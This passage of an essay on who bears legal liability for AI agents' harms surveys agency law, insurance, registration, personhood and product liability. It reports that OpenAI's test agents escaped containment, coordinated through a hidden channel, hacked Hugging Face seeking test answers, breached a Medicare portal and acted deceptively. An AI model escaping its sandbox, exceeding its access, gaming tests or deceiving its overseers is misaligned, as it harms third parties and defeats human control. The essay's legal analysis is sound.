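| UK test, in the ICO's draft | Can count as meaningful involvement | Counts only if the limits dictate the result |
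| AI Act, article 14 | Can form part of oversight | Can form part of it, if people can also monitor and stop the agent |

Limits work only if something other than the agent enforces them. Maya's agent misread its $500 limit, but a payment card with a $500 cap would have stopped the order. Even enforced limits don't stop an agent from treating borrowers unfairly while offering each of them a permitted plan.

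A bank with too many decisions to review should therefore combine enforced limits with checks on samples of the results, and admit that its decisions are automated. In the UK, it could then focus its reviewers on borrowers who contest the outcome, as long as it followed the rules on sensitive data. In the EU, it would first need to qualify for one of article 22's exceptions.

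## Who answers when no operator exists

A bank that admits its decisions are automated can still be sued. It is harder to say who should be responsible when an AI agent does something nobody asked for, or keeps running after the person who started it has gone. One possibility is to treat the software as a legal agent, so that whoever it acts for is responsible for what it does, much as a shop is responsible for what its sales staff do.

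### Can software be an agent in law?

Deborah DeMott, the law professor who drafted the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the standard summary of US agency law, thinks software can't be a legal agent. *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026) reviews her argument that software is not a person, so it can't consent to the role, owe anyone loyalty or pay for losses out of its own assets, however independently it runs. DeMott calls it "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user".

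DeMott nevertheless thinks that one part of agency law, apparent authority, could help outsiders. If a company leads people to believe that someone may act for it, the company is bound by what that person agrees to, even if it had privately forbidden the deal. People who deal with an AI agent can't see its instructions either, so a company that presents its agent as able to make deals could be held to those deals.

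Mik doubts that apparent authority adds much, because if the software is a tool, its user is responsible for it anyway. The doctrine also assumes that the customer sees two parties, a principal and someone acting for it, and Mik doubts that shoppers distinguish between Amazon and Amazon's bot. The doctrine would fit even worse if the software worked out of sight or dealt only with another AI agent.

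The Canadian case *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) is a useful test of these views. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. But according to the page it linked to, the airline gave no such refunds after travel. When Moffatt claimed the difference in fare, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

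The tribunal in British Columbia read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected it. It treated the chatbot as part of the website, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and awarded C$650.88 in damages.

That reasoning supports Mik's view of how customers see a chatbot. But Air Canada would probably have lost under agency law too, because a principal is normally responsible for what its agent tells customers in the course of the job. To win, Air Canada needed the chatbot to be an independent party, which neither DeMott nor Mik would accept. Whether a company's own public chatbot is called an agent therefore makes little difference to the company's liability.

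The label matters more when software makes promises that nobody expected. Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* describes a claim that OpenAI is bound by a contract its chatbot tried to sign. Apparent authority has to come from the principal's own words or conduct, so the chatbot's assurance that it could sign would not be enough. The business owner would need something from OpenAI itself, such as marketing that suggested ChatGPT could make contracts for the company.

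Applying agency law to AI would also change what a company is taken to know. The law normally treats a principal as knowing whatever its agent knows that is relevant to the agent's work. DeMott warns that, under this rule, a company could be deemed to know everything its AI software had processed. Mik adds that the doctrine was made for human memory, and that information stored in a model's weights is difficult to extract.

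Neither point is a strong objection to a narrower rule. A legislature could treat a buyer as knowing what its agent recorded about a sale, without making the software a legal agent. In the earlier example, where an agent notices a seller's misplaced decimal point and orders a hundred units, that knowledge is in a log that anyone can read.

### The founder who doesn't look

Kolt describes a startup whose founder uses three AI agents without human oversight. One collects market data from websites, one searches patent databases for product ideas, and one writes forecasts for investors. The agents may breach the websites' terms of service, infringe patents and mislead the investors. Kolt doubts that courts could easily hold the founder vicariously liable, meaning liable for a wrong someone else committed.

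Vicarious liability usually depends on control, which is part of the difficulty. If courts asked how closely the founder actually controlled the agents, a founder who read every forecast would be more exposed to liability than one who read none, and the law would reward neglect. In employment cases, courts have largely avoided this problem by asking whether the employer had the *right* to control the work, even if the employer never used it. They could apply the same test to anyone who can set an agent's goal, limit its access and switch it off.

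Agency law may still reach the company that supplies the software. Blycha and colleagues cite *Mobley v Workday*, in which a federal court in California in 2024 allowed a claim that Workday, which sells AI screening tools, had acted as an agent of the employers who used them. The alleged agent was the company, a legal person with money, not its program.

### Four candidates

The table compares the possible defendants. The *user* is the person whose task the agent performs, such as Maya with her office chairs. The *deployer*, such as Air Canada, is the organisation that puts an agent to work or offers it to others. The *developer* builds the model or the agent. One company can be all three.

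| Candidate | What a claimant must usually prove | What liability encourages | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | For a contract, that the user was using the system; for an injury, careless instructions or supervision | Clear instructions and enforced spending limits | Most users can't inspect the model and couldn't pay for a large loss |
| Deployer | Lack of reasonable care in choosing, limiting or monitoring the agent | Testing and monitoring, unless liability depends on actual control | It may be an empty company, or unable to see why the model failed |
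| Developer | Lack of reasonable care in design or testing, or a defect under strict product liability | Safer models, since one correction protects every user | It can't anticipate every use, or recall a model that others have downloaded and altered |
| The agent | Nothing that a court could hear, since nobody can sue it | Nothing, unless its designers make it respond to penalties | It has no legal personality and no assets |

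The user is usually the easiest of the four to find but has the least influence over how the model behaves, so a rule that held only the user liable would create another moral crumple zone. In most cases the deployer is the better first defendant, because it chose to use the agent and can restrict what the agent may do. If a fault in the model caused the harm, the deployer can also recover damages from the developer, but only if their contract allows it and the developer can pay.

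### California removes an excuse

Under AB 316, a California statute in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the claimant cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still raise other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

Under California's AB 316, a company couldn't escape liability by calling its chatbot an independent actor. But the law doesn't make anybody liable. In the Law Commission's example of a cleaning robot, a family suing for negligence would still have to show what the maker did wrong.

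Courts will also have to distinguish the forbidden argument that the agent acted on its own from the permitted argument that no reasonable developer could have foreseen what it did. A defendant could present much the same evidence for both.

A German court reached a similar result without a special statute. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court ordered xAI to stop its chatbot, Grok, from repeating a false claim about how the campaign group Campact was funded. The court treated the posts on Grok's account as xAI's own statements.

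### The EU's one directive out of two

The EU has gone further for physical injuries and some property damage. Its new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must put it into national law. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

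Proving a defect in a neural network could be impossible for an ordinary person, so the directive eases the burden of proof. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that they are likely. When judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer also remains responsible for defects caused by later updates under its control.

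The directive's limits matter as much for AI agents, which mostly work with money and information. Only natural persons can claim, and they can recover for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work. They can't recover for financial loss alone, so the directive would not have helped Moffatt, whose only loss was the price difference on a ticket, and it wouldn't return Maya's $5,000.

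The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022 for cases that depend on fault, would have covered some of these claims. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presume that a defendant's proven fault caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Anyone whose loss falls outside the product directive must therefore rely mainly on the national contract and fault rules of the 27 member states.

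### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The attack lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the test answers, and found that they had accessed five customer datasets, according to *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026).

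Other incidents emerged later. OpenAI's agents had entered an Australian Medicare data portal in June but did not reach individuals' medical records. The Australian government learned of this almost three months afterwards, and OpenAI apologised (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*).

Attribution is unusually simple here. OpenAI developed the models, deployed them and set the task, so it doesn't matter which of those roles should carry the liability. The remaining question is whether the law provides a remedy or punishment for anything OpenAI did. The table shows the main responses by early December 2026.

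| Response | Legal basis | What it could lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Non-profit group sues OpenAI, September | California's unfair competition and anti-hacking laws | An order against further unauthorised access |
| Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX companies, November | California's unfair competition law | A court order |
| California sues OpenAI, November | Unfair competition law and public nuisance | Orders, penalties, restitution and surrender of profits |
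| Alabama subpoenas OpenAI | State consumer protection law | Possible enforcement |
| European Commission considers formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic | EU AI Act | Fines of up to 3% of yearly sales |
| US criminal law | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | No charges reported |

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, brought the September civil case, which CNBC described as apparently the first public attempt to hold an AI developer liable for harm by its rogue systems. LASST seeks no damages, and Hugging Face is not a party (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). LASST alleges that about 1,200 agents communicated through a hidden channel, that about 700 of them joined the attack, and that OpenAI ran the tests without the filters meant to stop dangerous hacking. OpenAI calls the case "completely without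 merit".

LASST relies on AB 316 to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents. That may not be enough, because most of the offences in California's anti-hacking statute require someone to access a computer *knowingly*. AB 316 only removes a defence, so LASST would still have to prove that knowledge. LASST also has to show that it was harmed itself, and says it diverted staff and money to deal with the attack.

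The state's case depends less on who knew about the hacking as it happened. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and focuses on decisions people made. The complaint alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment, missed or ignored signs of escape in the preceding weeks, and misled the public about its safeguards. OpenAI allegedly told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. According to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

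This approach is more promising because a court can assess the precautions without deciding what the agents intended. The penalties may be small, though. California asks for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, so if a judge counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by both, the total would be $400,000. Counting misleading statements separately would raise the total, but a court order changing how OpenAI runs its tests would probably matter more than the fine.

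The November suit, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), is against several developers, not only OpenAI. One of its examples is a false report that an AI agent submitted to the Philadelphia police. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test* reports that Alabama's attorney general is examining OpenAI's safety controls and oversight.

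EU law also has a gap, because rules that start to apply when a product goes on sale are a poor fit for software that can attack someone while its developer is still testing it. The Product Liability Directive wouldn't help Hugging Face, because companies can't claim under it and the experimental models were not on the market. The AI Act also generally exempts research and testing before a model's release. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the break-ins. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, expected that formal investigations could begin in December.

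The law professor Paul Ohm told a US Senate hearing that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the July attack, they would read like a confession. But a criminal charge would require proof of that employee's state of mind, and there was no such employee. Under the Justice Department's policy on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time of the access, the facts that made it unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the department, would not bring such a charge under the present statute (Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

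Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company could claim ignorance, and that after several incidents a developer knows what its agents can do. This is a good argument for negligence and perhaps recklessness. It's weaker for crimes that require knowledge, because a developer can know that agents sometimes break into computers without knowing that one is breaking into a particular computer now. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. As with spoofing, prosecutors would have a much better case if an employee had seen what the agents were doing and let them continue.

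Florida has a criminal investigation into OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged role in a mass shooting (ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*).

### Making the person who could prevent the harm pay

Economists who study accident law have long argued that a loss should fall on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost. For an AI agent, that might be the developer if the model failed to follow clear instructions, the deployer if the agent had access it didn't need, or the user if the instruction was reckless. In the Hugging Face attack, that party was plainly OpenAI, because it controlled the test environment.

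The main objection is cost, because three companies and a user can each claim that another was better placed to act, and experts would have to reconstruct what the agent did before a court could decide. The injured person may have run out of money by then. Great Britain avoids much of this for self-driving cars because a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, accepts responsibility before the car goes on the road. Legislators could do the same for other agents by making the deployer pay victims first and letting it recover the money from the others.

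A test based on ability to prevent harm could also reward companies for giving up control of their agents. A deployer should not benefit from having given its agent no off switch, so the test would have to cover precautions the deployer could have taken earlier.

### A registered owner for every agent

Blycha and colleagues propose registering AI systems as legal objects, each tied to one or more identified legal persons. A registered agent would carry machine-readable legal terms that software checks before the agent acts. Revoking the agent's authority would work as a "legal kill switch". Organisations would admit only registered agents to their systems. A shop dealing with an unfamiliar agent could then find out who answers for it.

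Registration would help with identification, as number plates do for cars, but it wouldn't make the registered person solvent. Someone could register a thousand agents to a company with £1 in the bank, unless the registry also required money or insurance. Criminals wouldn't register, and Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework as one of its limits.

It is also unclear what should be registered. OpenAI's 700 agents could require 700 registrations, or one for the model or the test. An agent that copies itself might need a new entry within seconds. It may be more practical to register the deployer's permission to run agents than to register each agent, with limits on how many it may run and what they may access. Registration would not have stopped the July attack, since everyone soon knew whose agents they were.

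### Insurance

Most countries require drivers to carry insurance so that a victim can be paid even when the driver is poor. An insurer that covered AI agents would have a reason to demand logs, spending limits and tests, and to charge careless deployers more.

Insurers price car accidents from decades of claims, mostly unrelated to one another. They have little such data on AI agents, and a faulty update could lead thousands of agents to make the same costly mistake on the same day. Some insurers are moving away from covering AI. Since January 2026, standard policy wording has allowed US insurers to exclude generative AI from general business liability cover. Insurance also usually excludes deliberate wrongdoing and fines, so it cannot replace criminal law.

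A government could start by requiring insurance, up to a fixed amount, for agents that can spend large sums or control machinery. Small deployers might still be unable to buy it, which would leave the market to large companies. That could be acceptable for an agent that operates a crane, but probably not for one that books restaurants.

### Making the agent a legal person

A legislature could make an AI agent a legal person, as legislatures have done with companies. The agent could then own assets, buy insurance and be sued in its own name. Mik points out that legal capacity comes from a legislator's decision, not from technical sophistication. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider "electronic person" status for the most sophisticated robots. Many experts objected, and in 2020 the Parliament decided no such status was needed. Utah has since barred its public bodies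 from recognising AI as a legal person.

The most serious objection to personhood is that it could protect the people behind the agent. A developer could give an agent $1,000, let it cause $1 million of damage and point claimants to the agent's empty account. Companies create the same risk, but they have directors whom a court can question, disqualify or imprison. Requiring agents to hold a minimum amount of capital would help claimants, but compulsory insurance could compensate them without creating a new kind of person.

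Existing company law may allow something similar. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that a person could set up a US limited liability company, write an agreement that puts software in charge, and then leave the company. But many state statutes dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days, and a court might refuse to recognise the arrangement anyway.

### Agents that follow the law

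The proposals so far are mostly about who pays. *Law-Following AI* (2025) instead suggests designing agents to refuse illegal actions even when their principals want them. Under this approach, the law would impose duties directly on agents without giving them rights or making them legal persons. In high-stakes settings, especially government, a deployer would have to show that an agent follows the law before using it.

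The article contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would harm their principal too much. Making the principal liable deters a henchman from wrongs that someone is likely to detect and trace, but does little to prevent others. It does even less when the principal is an official whose legal immunity blocks claims for damages. These limits are a good reason to want more than liability rules.

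But a duty on the agent compensates nobody if the agent breaks it, so a human or company must still answer for failures. The article presents the idea as a complement to liability. Designers also can't yet make models obey reliably. California's complaint describes OpenAI's models as unpredictable and willing to act deceptively to finish a task.

Break-ins like these would be legal if the target's owner had agreed to them, as in a proper security test. An agent in such a test could break the law by mistaking which computers were part of the exercise, even if it were strongly motivated to obey. *Law-Following AI* accepts that agents should be able to take some legal risks, since one that refused every doubtful action would be of little use. Somebody would have to decide how much risk to allow, and the article leaves open which laws should apply outside high-stakes uses.

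### An agent that outlives its deployer

Suppose Victor, a sole trader in Leeds, sets up an AI agent to buy and resell concert tickets. He pays for two years of server time and gives the agent a cryptocurrency wallet. Victor dies in March. The agent keeps trading, and in June it sells 200 people tickets to a cancelled concert.

If the software were an agent in law, its authority would have ended when Victor died, or at the latest when it had notice of his death. If it is a tool, nobody is using it in any ordinary sense. The buyers could claim against Victor's estate, but the executor may have already distributed the money or never have heard of the agent. An executor who knew about the agent and left it running would be a better defendant. AB 316 wouldn't help the buyers, even in California, because it bars a defense and they would still need someone to sue.

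If Victor had traded through a company that was later dissolved, the company's property would have passed to the Crown under English law. The buyers could ask a court to restore the company to the register, generally within six years. Restoration would give them a company to sue but not necessarily any money. If the company had been insured, they might be able to claim directly from its insurer, so insurance would help them more than a registered name.

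Claimants who can't find out who deployed an agent can still look for assets that a court could seize. Courts have long allowed claims against a ship itself, which they can arrest and then sell if its owner doesn't appear. A court could in principle seize the agent's crypto wallet in the same way, if someone who holds the keys or runs an exchange can carry out the order.

Some software can't be controlled even by the people who made it. Tornado Cash is a set of programs that mixes cryptocurrency to hide where it came from, and its creators made some of them impossible to change or remove. In *Van Loon v Department of the Treasury* (2024), a US appeals court held that the Treasury could not sanction the unchangeable programs as someone's property, because nobody could own or control them. An AI agent is easier to stop, since it needs a computer to run on and usually a company that supplies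 the model. But an agent whose model is small enough to run on hijacked machines might not need consent from the machines' owners or the model's supplier.

Stopping such an agent and compensating its victims therefore need separate rules. The law could require a hosting company or model provider to suspend an agent once the company has good reason to believe nobody is responsible for it. Authorisation could also expire unless a living person or an active company renewed it every few months. Victor's agent would then have stopped by itself in the summer, though perhaps after the June sales.

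The UK's Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers, using a levy on motor insurers. A similar fund for AI agents could collect from deployers, developers or their insurers. This would be unfair to careful companies, which would pay for strangers' abandoned software, but otherwise the loss would fall on Victor's 200 customers, who are even less able to prevent it.
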